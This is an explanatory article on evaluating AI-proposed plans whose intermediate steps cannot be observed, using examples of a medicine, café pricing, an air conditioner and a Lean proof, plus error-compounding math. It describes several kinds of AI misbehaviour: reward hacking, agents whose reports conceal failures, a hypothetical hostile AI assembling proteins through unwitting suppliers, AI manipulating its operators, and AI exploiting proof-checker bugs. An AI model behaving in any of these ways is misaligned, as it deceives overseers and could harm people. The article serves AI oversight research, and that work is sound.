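# Judging AI plans by their predicted outcomes when the steps in between cannot be observed

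## Plans, outcomes and the steps between them that nobody observes

Judging an AI system's plan by its predicted outcome means forecasting what would happen if someone carried out the plan, and accepting or rejecting it on that basis. People often judge advice this way, as when an investor considers a broker's tip or a health ministry considers a proposed vaccination schedule. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, treat the practice as a distinct problem for two reasons. AI systems now propose designs and courses of action whose effects their users cannot work out for themselves. Developers also train the systems on these judgements, so errors in the judgements affect what the systems later propose.

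A *plan* here is any output of an AI system that has its effects only when someone or something carries it out, such as a list of actions, a design, a piece of code or a recommendation. Its *outcome* is the state of the world it brings about, including side effects, which can differ from what anyone measures or reports. If a shop's satisfaction scores rise while its customers end up with worse products, the worse products are part of the outcome, whatever the scores show. The *evaluator* is the person, group or AI system that decides whether the plan is acceptable, or how much credit the AI system earns for it in training. Some of the processes that lead from plan to outcome are *opaque steps*, which the evaluator either cannot observe or does not understand well enough to predict where they lead.

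These steps matter because a plan's value usually lies in its results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI advisers, starts from the premise that in many settings, how helpful an output is depends on what happens after a person reads it and acts on it.

### Writing the problem down

Let *a* stand for the plan. Carrying it out puts the world into a state s₁, which leads to s₂, and so on up to sₙ, the last state that counts in judging the plan. The number of steps, or the time they take, is the *horizon*. U(sₙ) is a number for how good that last state is. The same plan can turn out in different ways, so the quantity that matters in advance is an average over the possible final states, each weighted by its probability:

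E[U | a] = Σ P(sₙ | a) × U(sₙ)

The evaluator does not know the true probabilities and has to rely on a *world model*, which is anything used to predict what an action leads to, such as a simulator, a trained network or a person's understanding of how things work. An imperfect world model gives an estimate of E[U | a], and the evaluator has to decide based on that estimate.

An evaluator can value every outcome correctly and still approve a harmful plan because one probability is wrong. Suppose a medicine is worth +10 to each patient it helps and −200 to each patient it injures. An evaluator who believes that it injures one patient in a hundred and helps the rest will compute 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9 and approve it. If it really injures one in ten, the true figure is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. Such an error often comes from a *latent variable*, a fact that bears on the judgement but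 that the evaluator does not observe directly, such as a gene that makes some patients react badly. Many errors are harmless. A forecast that is too high by the same amount for every plan still ranks the plans correctly, though it may lead the evaluator to approve some that deserve rejection.

Liang and colleagues use a fuller version of this set-up, in which utility is the sum of the rewards at every step, with later rewards discounted. The short version is equivalent if the final state includes a record of what happened on the way. Their version also makes explicit that a person's forecast depends on what that person believes after interacting with the AI system, and that the system's output can change that belief. A rosy description of a plan can therefore raise the forecast without changing the plan's true expected value.

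### A medicine and a price cut

Suppose an AI system proposes a DNA sequence for a new medicine. Six links connect the proposal to its outcome. A link is *observable* if the evaluator can see it directly, *testable* if an affordable experiment would show whether it holds before anyone commits to the proposal, and *opaque* otherwise.

| Link | Label | What the evaluator has to go on |
|---|---|---|
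| The AI system proposes a DNA sequence | Observable | Every letter of the sequence |
| A laboratory makes the protein that the sequence encodes | Observable | Routine checks that the protein is present and pure |
| The protein folds into a shape | Testable | Computer predictions, then measurements of the shape |
| The protein binds its target | Testable | Binding experiments, which many AI designs fail |
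| The protein acts in a living body | Opaque | Animal studies and small trials, which cover part of the matter |
| Doctors prescribe the medicine to many people | Opaque | Very little until it happens, then incomplete reports |

The labels reflect what the evaluator can observe as much as the biology, and they change as instruments improve. Being "testable" also doesn't mean being easy to test. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes AI's slower progress in biology than in mathematics or physics to biology's dependence on laboratory work. Predictions made on a computer do not remove that dependence. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*, which describes a model for designing proteins, acknowledges that computer evaluations of such models are often of limited value because it is unclear whether better scores lead to real-world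 usefulness.

A trial that began on 1 October 2026 shows where the testable part of the chain ends. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Generate's GB-5267* (2026), a patient in Buffalo became the first to receive an AI-designed treatment for ovarian cancer, made from her own immune cells. The trial will enrol 18 people to find out whether doctors can give the dose safely. Later trials would have to test whether tumours shrink. Developers of such treatments have long ranked candidates by how tightly they bind, but binding belongs to the fourth link and is only a proxy for the fifth, which is the one that matters to the patient.

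The people who carry out a plan may also see little of it. An essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes a hypothetical hostile AI system that emails DNA sequences to firms that mail back proteins, then persuades someone to mix them. Each firm can see only its own order, and the person mixing the proteins sees only what is in the beaker.

Plans outside biology can also depend on steps that nobody observes. Suppose an AI system advises a chain of cafés to cut its prices by a tenth. The owner can observe the new price list, and can test how customers respond by trying the cut in three branches for a month. But rivals decide in private how to respond, and a cut in three branches may be too small to provoke the response that a cut in all of them would. Unlike proteins, rivals also react to what they think the owner will do next. Two years later the owner can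 read the profit off the accounts, but not what the profit would have been at the old prices, so the owner can still only guess how much the plan contributed.

### Opaque reasoning and an opaque world

An evaluator may not know how an AI system arrived at a plan, and may not know what effects the plan will have. People often confuse these two kinds of ignorance.

Much of the work on overseeing AI concerns the AI's reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes four things a monitor might have access to: the model's internal activations, the raw text it generates while working towards an answer (its "chain of thought"), a summary of that text released by the provider, or an explanation written for the user. Conclusions drawn from one do not automatically hold for another. In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute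 report that draws on 25 expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examine five sources of information for overseers: a model's behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal workings, its memory and training for honesty. They expect the foundations of present oversight to erode unless developers intervene. All five sources provide information about the AI system, so even if they all worked perfectly, an evaluator would know why the system expected a protein to bind its target but might not know that the protein also binds to something in the heart.

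Unlike a plan with unobserved steps, a formal mathematical proof can be checked line by line by a computer. This works no matter what produced the proof or how strange its route is, because its correctness doesn't depend on events in the outside world.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's research programme on the risks of very capable AI, uses two terms that fit this distinction well. An *intrinsic* reason for a harmful output is a factor present in the AI system or its training, which the system could in principle predict. An *extrinsic* reason lies in the environment. Their example of an extrinsic reason is a normally funny joke about death, told to a user who is at a funeral that the AI system has not been told about. A more serious example is a new chemical compound with destructive properties that neither the designers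 nor the AI system foresaw. Shah and colleagues say that knowing everything the AI system knows would not help with the compound.

Researchers disagree about how worrying such cases are. Shah and colleagues classify them as mistakes, think that ordinary safety engineering handles most of them, and consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than harm from misuse or from systems that knowingly act against their developers' wishes. They make an exception for military uses and for AI systems that do novel scientific research. The exception for research matters a great deal here, because evaluators are least able to forecast the consequences of novel designs.

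Judging plans by their predicted outcomes is hard mainly because the world is hard to predict, but the AI system's reasoning also matters when the system knows something about the world that the evaluator does not. In the comments on johnswentworth's *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), leogao distinguishes three situations: the AI system intends the harm, foresees it as a side effect and proceeds anyway, or does not realise that it will happen. Access to the system's knowledge could expose the harm in the first two situations, but not in the third, because the system does not know about it.

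### How judgements become rewards

Evaluators accept or reject finished plans, and training also uses their verdicts. In *reinforcement learning*, an AI system tries actions and receives a number, the *reward*, and training adjusts the system so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. *MONA*, another Google DeepMind paper (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), gives the standard objective as the expected sum of the current reward and all later ones, usually with the later ones discounted. A system trained on this objective can learn to take a step that brings no reward now because it makes later reward possible.

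A simple formula can define the reward in a game, but nobody has one for good advice, so developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and that model's scores serve as the reward. The raters normally see the output but not its consequences, so they have to predict how well it will turn out. Training therefore moves the system towards plans that raters expect to go well. Those plans may not actually go well, which makes *reward hacking* possible. Farquhar and colleagues define this as achieving high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it.

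*Outcome-based training* rewards an AI system for the measured results of what it does, while *process-based training* rewards individual steps that an evaluator finds sensible, without using their results. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay by the research organisation Ought, illustrates both with an AI business adviser. The outcome-based version learns from business returns and comes to favour whatever looks good in hindsight. The process-based version imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand, with AI tools to help the supervisor examine them. Ought points out that collecting outcome data for long-range forecasts and policy decisions is somewhere between expensive and impossible.

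The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines outcome and process rewards for systems that solve problems by writing out their reasoning. An outcome reward is 1 if a verifier accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward is a sum of scores, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, one for each intermediate step. Outcome rewards are easy to compute wherever a verifier exists, but they don't show which step caused a failure. Process rewards give denser feedback, but they take more work to collect and are easier to hack if the scoring is badly specified. The textbook's "outcome" is narrower than the one that matters for plans. A mathematics problem ends with the final answer, but in the medicine example the final answer is a DNA sequence, and the outcome comes five links later.

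### Before, during and after

An evaluator can check a plan before, during or after its execution. Taylor and colleagues divide the oversight of AI systems similarly, into audits before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigation after incidents.

Before execution, the evaluator can see the plan, any explanation that comes with it, and the results of whatever tests and simulations there was time for. The evaluator can only predict the outcome, which makes this *foresight evaluation*. An AI system that only displays plans for people to approve, the design at issue in a 2012 dispute among AI safety researchers, relies heavily on this kind of evaluation. Some advance checks can be almost mechanical. Shah and colleagues describe "shields", separate systems that verify that each action is safe before it is taken, and cite an AI system for cooling data centres that used one. That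 works because engineers can write down the safe operating range of a data centre, which nobody can do for a human body or a market.

As a plan is carried out, the evaluator can see its early steps one by one and can in principle stop it. But AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, may do too much to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes intermediate actions that arrive faster than users can meaningfully review them, and agents whose reports conceal failures. Stopping may not help either, since emergency switches and rollbacks might not be effective for agents, especially when their actions are irreversible, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Stopping is also hard in the cancer trial, because the cells in GB-5267 are meant to multiply and persist in the patient, so a doctor cannot simply withhold the next dose as with a pill. It helps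 to go slowly, and Shah and colleagues recommend deployment in stages, as with self-driving cars, so that developers can fix problems that appear at low stakes before raising the stakes.

In *hindsight evaluation*, the evaluator judges a plan after execution, with its results in view. The judgement can come earlier if simulated results stand in for real ones. Real results are the best evidence available, but the measurements miss some effects and come before others have occurred. As the café owner's accounts show, they do not separate the plan's contribution from everything else that happened. Real results also come too late for some purposes. Shah and colleagues recall that scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. The scientists had to rule this out by theoretical analysis, because the only direct test was to set one off.

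## The argument that people cannot foresee the consequences of an AI's output

When real results would come too late, an evaluator has only what can be worked out beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and wrote its essay about the mail-order proteins, argued there in 2022 that this will not be enough for the plans people would most want from an advanced AI system. His argument takes up a few entries in a long list of reasons to expect such systems to kill everyone. It has four steps:

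1. An AI system's output takes effect by passing through the real world, a huge domain that people know only in part.
2. To tell from the output whether its effects will be good, people need a model of that domain that covers those effects.
3. An AI system is worth consulting on a hard task because it has worked out something about the domain that people do not know. At the least, it has found that some sequence of actions leads to the result they want.
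4. The most useful outputs are therefore ones whose effects people cannot check before acting on them.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an air conditioner. People of the thirteenth century who were shown its complete and correct design would not be able to tell why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics that nobody had yet discovered. His main concern in this passage is the human brain, which people also understand poorly. He expects that a sufficiently capable AI system could influence its operators by methods they would not understand even if they saw the strategy. The example applies equally to medicines and machines.

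### Testing the premises

People can sometimes forecast a plan's consequences even though they only partly understand the world it takes effect in. An engineer designing a footbridge does not know where the flaws in the steel are, so they make the bridge much stronger than it needs to be. How well an evaluator can forecast depends on how much they know about the particular links the plan relies on. In the medicine example, the evaluator understands some links well, such as routine laboratory chemistry, and knows almost nothing about others.

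People need a model of the domain to judge a design just by reading it, but they need much less of one if they can try it out. A thirteenth-century household with electricity could have run an air conditioner for an afternoon and seen that it cools a room, without knowing why. But even after a whole summer, they would not have learned that the gas inside many twentieth-century machines damages the ozone layer when it leaks. Without a theory, an evaluator can confirm the effects that appear in a trial but has no reason to look for others.

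An AI system can also be worth consulting even if it knows no more than people do. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks AI systems may transform the world through speed and low cost well before they understand much of it better than people do. People can probably follow a plan that they could have produced themselves given another year. But Christiano concedes that training may find opaque models of the world more efficiently than anything resembling human science. AI systems would then know things that people don't, even if they were trying to help.

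The weakest part of the argument is its final inference. Even if an AI system needed some piece of knowledge to find a plan, a person may not need the same knowledge to check it. Someone who could never have guessed the combination of a safe can confirm it by turning the dial. Much of the debate has been about how often plans can be checked without the knowledge needed to find them.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

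Christiano says that in his experience of research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every field. He gave several examples. A mediocre researcher in theoretical computer science can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Judging a piece of software takes less work than writing it, provided the judge can use the software, ask for explanations and demand good tests. Confirming that general relativity explains known phenomena is far easier than inventing the theory. Anyone who can run experiments on a quantum computer can find out whether it works.

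Most of these checks rely on a finished product or existing observations. The example closest to foresight evaluation is judging a computer chip's design and manufacturing process before anyone builds the chip. Christiano thinks this too is almost certainly easier than producing the design, but says he has less first-hand experience with it.

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds everyday examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve, but checking the solution takes moments. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but checking whether it works properly is quick.

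John Wentworth thinks that such lists come from a biased sample. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he traces the intuition that checking is easier than solving to a class of problems called NP, which are roughly those whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these are very hard to solve, but this shows that checking is easier than solving only for problems where checking is easy. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

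He suspects that everyday experience is biased in the same way, because people prefer to outsource work they can check. An Instagram user can see whether photos load, but not whether passwords are safe.

A critic in the comments on Wentworth's post replied that an evaluator does not have to settle every case. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that is barely taller, they can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring it precisely. Likewise, an evaluator can reject any program that does not obviously stop. Wentworth answered that this works less well against an adversary, who would look for a program that seems obviously fine but isn't.

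They also disagreed about detecting fraud and reviewing scientific papers. Wentworth argued that these tasks look easy only because nobody expects investigators or reviewers to catch everything. The critic thought that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat. That seems right for work done in many small pieces, where developers can respond to each failure they catch. It is much less reassuring for a single plan with irreversible effects, because a single missed failure could cause harm that developers can't undo.

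The critic's best point was that a security hole in a program may be extremely hard to discover but quite easy to confirm once somebody points it out. He had looked at results from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks quickly once someone showed them where to look. Jan Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, proposes to use this by having a second AI model point out possible bugs for a person to judge. Another commenter objected that approval requires confirming that there are no flaws, which is different from confirming one that has been pointed out.

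Software is also easier to judge than many plans because a doubter can demonstrate a security hole by attacking the program. If a reviewer warns that a new medicine will damage patients' kidneys after ten years, nobody can demonstrate the damage in advance, so the evaluator has to weigh the warning using the same incomplete knowledge of the body that made the medicine hard to judge.

Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), using household goods as examples. He writes that when he thoroughly researches an object in his home, he usually finds a flaw that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. One of his examples is a desk, chair and screen that make him hold his neck at an awkward angle. He adjusts without thinking, the pain comes later, and it takes some effort to work out the cause. Since buyers don't notice such defects, manufacturers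 have little reason to fix them. Similarly, he can check a biomedical paper for signs of invented data or misused statistics, but the paper does not contain enough information for him to tell whether its result is right.

One commenter there objected that Wentworth had changed the subject, since checking can be easier than producing without being easy. An unnoticed flaw in a refrigerator is evidence against the claim that checking is easier only if building a better refrigerator would have been easier than noticing the flaw. Another said that Christiano does not believe checking is generally easy, and that he considers hiring, for instance, hard because it is difficult to tell whether someone is good at a job.

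The objection is fair, but it also limits how well Christiano's claim answers Yudkowsky. Because checking is easier than producing, it makes sense to buy a refrigerator instead of building one. But whether to approve a plan depends on whether the evaluator can check it well enough, and a plan far beyond people's ability to produce can still be somewhat beyond their ability to check. Wentworth adds that if people's survival depends on a system having a property they cannot verify, verifying all its other properties will not save them.

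### The air conditioner with one hose

In 2022, Wentworth and Christiano argued about whether buyers can judge an ordinary appliance. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds…*, Wentworth looked up the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon, a portable machine with an average of 4.7 stars out of 5. Its single hose blows hot air out of the window. That air comes from the room, so warm air from outside leaks in through gaps all over the house to replace it. Buyers feel the cool air in front of the machine and do not blame it for the warmth elsewhere. Only four of 104 reviewers gave it one star, and Wentworth found no review that mentioned the leak. A second hose, supplying outdoor air to carry the heat away, would fix the problem cheaply. He concluded that industries fix the problems people notice, and that waiting longer does not make other problems noticeable.

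Christiano replied that the loss was smaller than Wentworth implied and that many buyers might reasonably accept it for the convenience. The exhaust is usually hotter than the outdoor air, so the machine still removes more heat than leaks back in. If the room is at 21 °C, the outdoor air at 38 °C and the exhaust at 54 °C, the exhaust is 33 degrees hotter than the room and the air replacing it is 17 degrees hotter, so the machine loses about half its cooling. Most people cool their rooms by less than 17 degrees, and Christiano put the typical loss at 25–30%. He also thought the official US efficiency rating probably accounted for it.

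Wentworth then found that the US Department of Energy's rating does count the incoming air, but gives about 80% of the weight to a test in which the outdoor air is only 1.6 °C warmer than the room, so the leak hardly affects the result. Christiano agreed that this overrated single-hose machines, though he thought by less than a factor of two. If so, expert evaluation had not solved the buyers' problem, because the regulator knew about the leak and its rating still understated the leak's effect on a hot day.

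To settle the matter, Wentworth announced a test in *Preregistration: Air Conditioner Test* and reported the results in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022). He attached a second hose made of cardboard to his own air conditioner, hung thermometers around the room and measured how much cooler the room was than the air outdoors. He had predicted that the second hose would increase this difference by at least 50%, and most likely double it. Christiano had predicted an increase of 33–43%. Both overestimated the increase, which was 10% with the fan on low and 19% with the fan on high.

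But the room was 7.3 °C cooler than outdoors with the machine switched off, perhaps because the neighbouring rooms were cool or because it warmed up slowly, so the measurement included coolness that the air conditioner did not produce. Wentworth therefore compared the room's temperature in each test with its temperature when the machine was off. By this measure, the machine cooled the room by 1.4 °C with one hose and 2.8 °C with two, on the high fan setting. Subtracting 7.3 °C from each indoor–outdoor difference instead gives 3.1 °C and 5.0 °C, which means the second hose increased the cooling by a factor of 1.6 rather than 2.

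Wentworth warned readers to be suspicious of his analysis because he had chosen it after seeing the data. He still stood by his view of the product, noting that a hose costs at most $20 and the machines cost $300–500. A commenter who had designed consumer products disagreed, arguing that the one-hose machine had made the room comfortable on a hot day, which is what people buy it for, and that people who want a two-hose machine can already buy one. The commenter also thought Wentworth was ignoring practical constraints such as the size of the box and how shoppers compare prices.

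Few physical products are as easy to check as this air conditioner, because the physics is well known, the machine is cheap and a test takes a day. Yet two well-informed people made wrong predictions, the test measured something other than what its designer intended, and the size of the flaw still depends on the choice of baseline. This is decent evidence that buyers and regulators miss things. It is much weaker evidence that they would miss a catastrophe, since the worst this flaw does is waste electricity and leave rooms warmer than they could be. Readers also easily understood the leak once Wentworth had pointed it out, as one would expect from Christiano's side of the argument.

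### A proof that people could check without understanding it

At the other extreme, people can check some outputs completely even if they cannot follow them. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers generally do the checking because there are so many steps.

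On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. The next day, before anyone could have read it, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several days later, mathematicians still had no complete human explanation of it, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

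The Lean and Mathlib communities based their verdict on four checks:

- Experts had carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several separate proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

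The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original could not interfere. The result would therefore hold even if the proof's author had been hostile.

Human readers are less dependable. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before anyone found the mistake. The theorem is true, and Hales lists it among those that now have formal proofs.

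The Riemann proof is a counterexample to the last step of Yudkowsky's argument, if that step is taken as a general claim. An AI system found something important that no person knew, and people could still check it. They could because someone had fully stated the property to check, that the hypothesis follows from the axioms of mathematics, and because whether it holds does not depend on events in the world.

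Even in mathematics, people have to check that a formal statement matches what they mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows all the numbers to be zero. It also reports that of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. To be sure that a recent formal proof about finite simple groups proves the right thing, someone would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions.

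The checking software can also have faults. *Riemann con leche* (Joachim Breitner, 2026) describes a series of bugs found in Lean's core and other checkers in 2026, and a worry that AI systems might exploit such bugs instead of finding real proofs. Breitner, who wrote one of the verified checkers, had not yet seen an AI agent try this without being told to.

Only small parts of the medicine example can be checked in this way. A computer can verify that the DNA sequence encodes the intended chain of amino acids, because the genetic code is a lookup table. It can also verify that the sequence contains no exact match to any entry on a given list of known toxins, or that the dose calculation has no arithmetic errors. These are facts about the text of the proposal. Once a cell starts to make the protein, a proof can only be about a model of the cell, and only experiments can show how closely real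 cells resemble the model.

People also cannot fully specify what it means for the medicine to do more good than harm. Wentworth gives the example of shopping for a refrigerator. If an AI system gave him a proof that a particular refrigerator was best by his own long-term values, he would not know whether it had made the right assumptions about those values. Formal methods often have the same problem in ordinary software. He thinks specifying exactly what he wants from a contractor's code would take at least as much work as writing the code.

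### Foreseeing every effect and ruling out catastrophe

Yudkowsky writes that if people can fully understand all the effects of an AI system's actions in advance, the system must be much weaker than humans in that domain. But people cannot foresee every effect of a new tax or bus route either, and they often have good reason to go ahead. Rejecting every plan whose effects cannot all be foreseen would rule out most human plans as well.

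His conclusion about extinction needs a different claim, that people cannot bring the chance of catastrophe down to an acceptable level. His standard for an acceptable level is lenient. He says he would accept a powerful AI system that carried out a world-saving task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Ruling out a catastrophe can be much easier than foreseeing every consequence, because an evaluator can sometimes limit the damage without knowing how it would come about. The doctors testing GB-5267 do not know how the modified cells will behave in a patient. But the first trial will enrol only 18 people, so even a disastrous result would harm far fewer people than the catastrophes considered in this debate. The café owner who tries a price cut in only three branches likewise limits the possible loss.

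Such limits are harder to find for anything that spreads by itself, like an engineered microbe released outdoors, or for a plan that gives an AI system control of something many people depend on. They are also hard to find when the plan works by changing people's minds, including the evaluator's, which was Yudkowsky's worry when he brought up the air conditioner.

Even when an evaluator cannot limit the damage, not knowing what a plan will do is not in itself a reason to expect a catastrophe. The argument needs a further reason, and Yudkowsky supplies one when he compares the AI system to an equally intelligent human who is trying to fool you. A hostile system needs to find only one harmful effect that the evaluator will overlook. If the system means well, a catastrophe would have to be an accident, and Google DeepMind's researchers consider such accidents a serious worry mainly in special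 cases such as novel scientific research.

Christiano acknowledges that slow harms are a problem for either kind of system. He writes that many bad actions have no consequences that people would recognise for many years, and that by then the world may be too complicated for them to judge whether the results are good. So his confidence that checking is easier than producing doesn't mean he is confident that people will catch everything that matters.

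Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what people need from AI. Yudkowsky thinks somebody must use a powerful AI system for a "pivotal act", a single intervention large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He believes there is no plan for such an act that people could use safely if they checked it but not otherwise. A pivotal act also cannot be limited to something as small as 18 patients or three cafés.

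Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. In his view, well-behaved AI systems can gradually reduce the danger by advancing safety research, demonstrating the risks convincingly and using up opportunities that a dangerous system might exploit. He expects early AI systems to manage impressive projects by combining skills learned on smaller tasks whose results are known quickly.

If Christiano is right, evaluators would mostly judge modest plans and might never have to approve one that changes the whole world at once. Yudkowsky's argument would then apply to fewer decisions. But modest plans interact, so an evaluator who has good grounds for approving each of a thousand plans may still be unable to predict their combined effects.

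## How prediction error grows with the number of unobserved steps

Even when each prediction about a plan is reliable, the chance that all of them are right can be low. Suppose a plan works only if twenty events go as the evaluator predicts, and each prediction has a 95% chance of being right regardless of whether the others are. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If each prediction has a 99% chance, it rises to about 82%. To be 90% sure of all twenty, the evaluator would need to be about 99.5% sure of each one.

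In practice the errors are often correlated. If all twenty predictions depend on one belief about the human body, they tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case they are all right 95% of the time and all wrong the other 5%, so the chain is as reliable as a single prediction. At the other extreme, no two predictions ever fail together, so the twenty 5% chances of failure add up to 100% and one prediction always fails. An evaluator who knows only that each prediction is 95% reliable can therefore conclude only that the chain's reliability is between 0% and 95%. If each prediction is 99% reliable, the range is 80% to 99%.

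A wrong prediction also matters less if later steps can bring events back on course, as when a pharmacist catches a doctor's dosing error. Suppose events have a 5% chance of going off course at each step and, once off course, a 50% chance of returning at each later step. The chance that they are on course is about 91% after twenty steps and still about 91% after two hundred.

### The simulation lemma

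This arithmetic treats each prediction as either right or wrong. A more general result, the *simulation lemma*, comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns a world model and uses it to choose actions. The lemma gives an upper limit on how far a plan's value in an imperfect model can be from its real-world value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work on exploration from 2002.

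Suppose the world passes through H steps, each of which brings a reward between 0 and 1, and V is the expected total. The model gives its own estimate, V̂. Its estimate of each step's reward is wrong by at most ε_R. Its probabilities for the next state are also slightly wrong, and the differences between them and the true probabilities, added up without regard to sign, come to at most ε_T. Then:

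|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R × H + ε_T × H(H − 1)/4

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, because a mistake about one reward affects only that reward. The second grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, because predicting the wrong next state can make every later reward in the forecast wrong too. A mistake at the first step can affect H − 1 later rewards, a mistake at the second can affect H − 2, and these add up to H(H − 1)/2. The remaining factor of one half appears because ε_T counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is in excess.

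When there is no fixed last step and rewards are discounted by a factor γ at each step, the *effective horizon* 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. At γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this quadratic growth as the reason some researchers run their learned models for fewer than ten steps at a time.

Lobel and Parr showed that the standard bound is too pessimistic over long horizons, because it can count more than 100% of the probability as misplaced. When the rewards are correct and the model misplaces a share p of the probability at each step, their bound is H − [1 − (1 − p)^H]/p. With p at 1%, the two bounds compare as follows, as a share of the largest possible total reward:

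| Steps | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 9.0% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 36.6% |
| 200 | 99.5% | 56.7% |
| 1,000 | 499.5% | 90.0% |

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also proves that the new bound cannot be improved, using a world with two states. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other gives 0, and the world never leaves the state it starts in. The model wrongly includes a 1% chance per step of leaving the rewarding state. After twenty steps, it predicts an 82% chance of still being there, the same figure as for twenty links at 99%, when the true chance is 100%. The paper therefore concludes that better guarantees will have to come from training simulators differently.

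The lemma gives a worst-case bound, and most forecasts will have smaller errors. But an evaluator needs to know ε_T to use it, and nobody knows ε_T for an opaque step. The survey also gives a version that uses the model's average error on its training data, plus a term for how much the new plan's behavior differs from the behavior that produced those data. The guarantee is therefore weaker for a novel plan than for a familiar one, even if the model has an excellent record, and choosing the best-looking of many plans makes this problem worse.

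### Errors that grow and errors that shrink

How close a forecast comes to the worst case depends largely on what each step does to the errors already present. Suppose every step adds a new error of at most e and multiplies the existing error by at most k. After n steps the total error is at most

e × (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹)

If k is 1, the error after twenty steps can reach 20e. If k is 2, it can exceed a million times e. If k is ½, it stays below 2e however many steps there are.

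Some systems keep magnifying small differences, a property called *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites Edward Lorenz's 1963 work for the finding that this limits prediction even when chance plays no part. If differences double at every step, a forecaster who measures the starting point a thousand times more precisely can predict only about ten more steps. In weather, the standard example, the error stops growing once it is as large as the weather's normal range. This is why Londoners can be confident that next July will be warmer than next January without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day.

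An endpoint can also be predictable because something is steering towards it. A club player facing a strong chess program cannot foresee its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program. The player can still be almost certain of losing, because the program responds to whatever they try with moves that lead towards a win, so a huge number of different games end the same way. Thousands of earlier games also confirm the forecast.

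The player can predict only who will win, not which pieces will be left on the board. That doesn't matter in chess, but side effects matter in a plan. The owner of the café chain might rightly expect a capable AI system to reach a sales target but not know what it would do to staff or suppliers on the way. The owner also has to be right about what goal the system is pursuing.

A chain of events *converges* if its steps bring different starting points closer together, which happens when k is below 1. Physical processes sometimes do this on their own, as when a cup of tea cools to room temperature however hot it was at first. In other cases someone measures the result and corrects it, like a nurse who adjusts a patient's insulin after each blood test. The correction has to come before the error grows too large, and it works only on what the nurse measures, so a patient with steady blood sugar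 can still have a side effect that the test cannot detect.

Outcomes can also be easier to predict across a large number of cases. An insurer can't tell which houses will burn down next year but can predict roughly how many, as long as the fires are mostly unrelated.

Anything that copies itself or provokes a reaction tends to push k above 1. A price cut can start a price war, and the modified cells in the ovarian cancer trial multiply inside the patient. An evaluator can sometimes recognise such a process without understanding it, and so at least know where a small forecasting error would be most dangerous.

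### How well forecasters do

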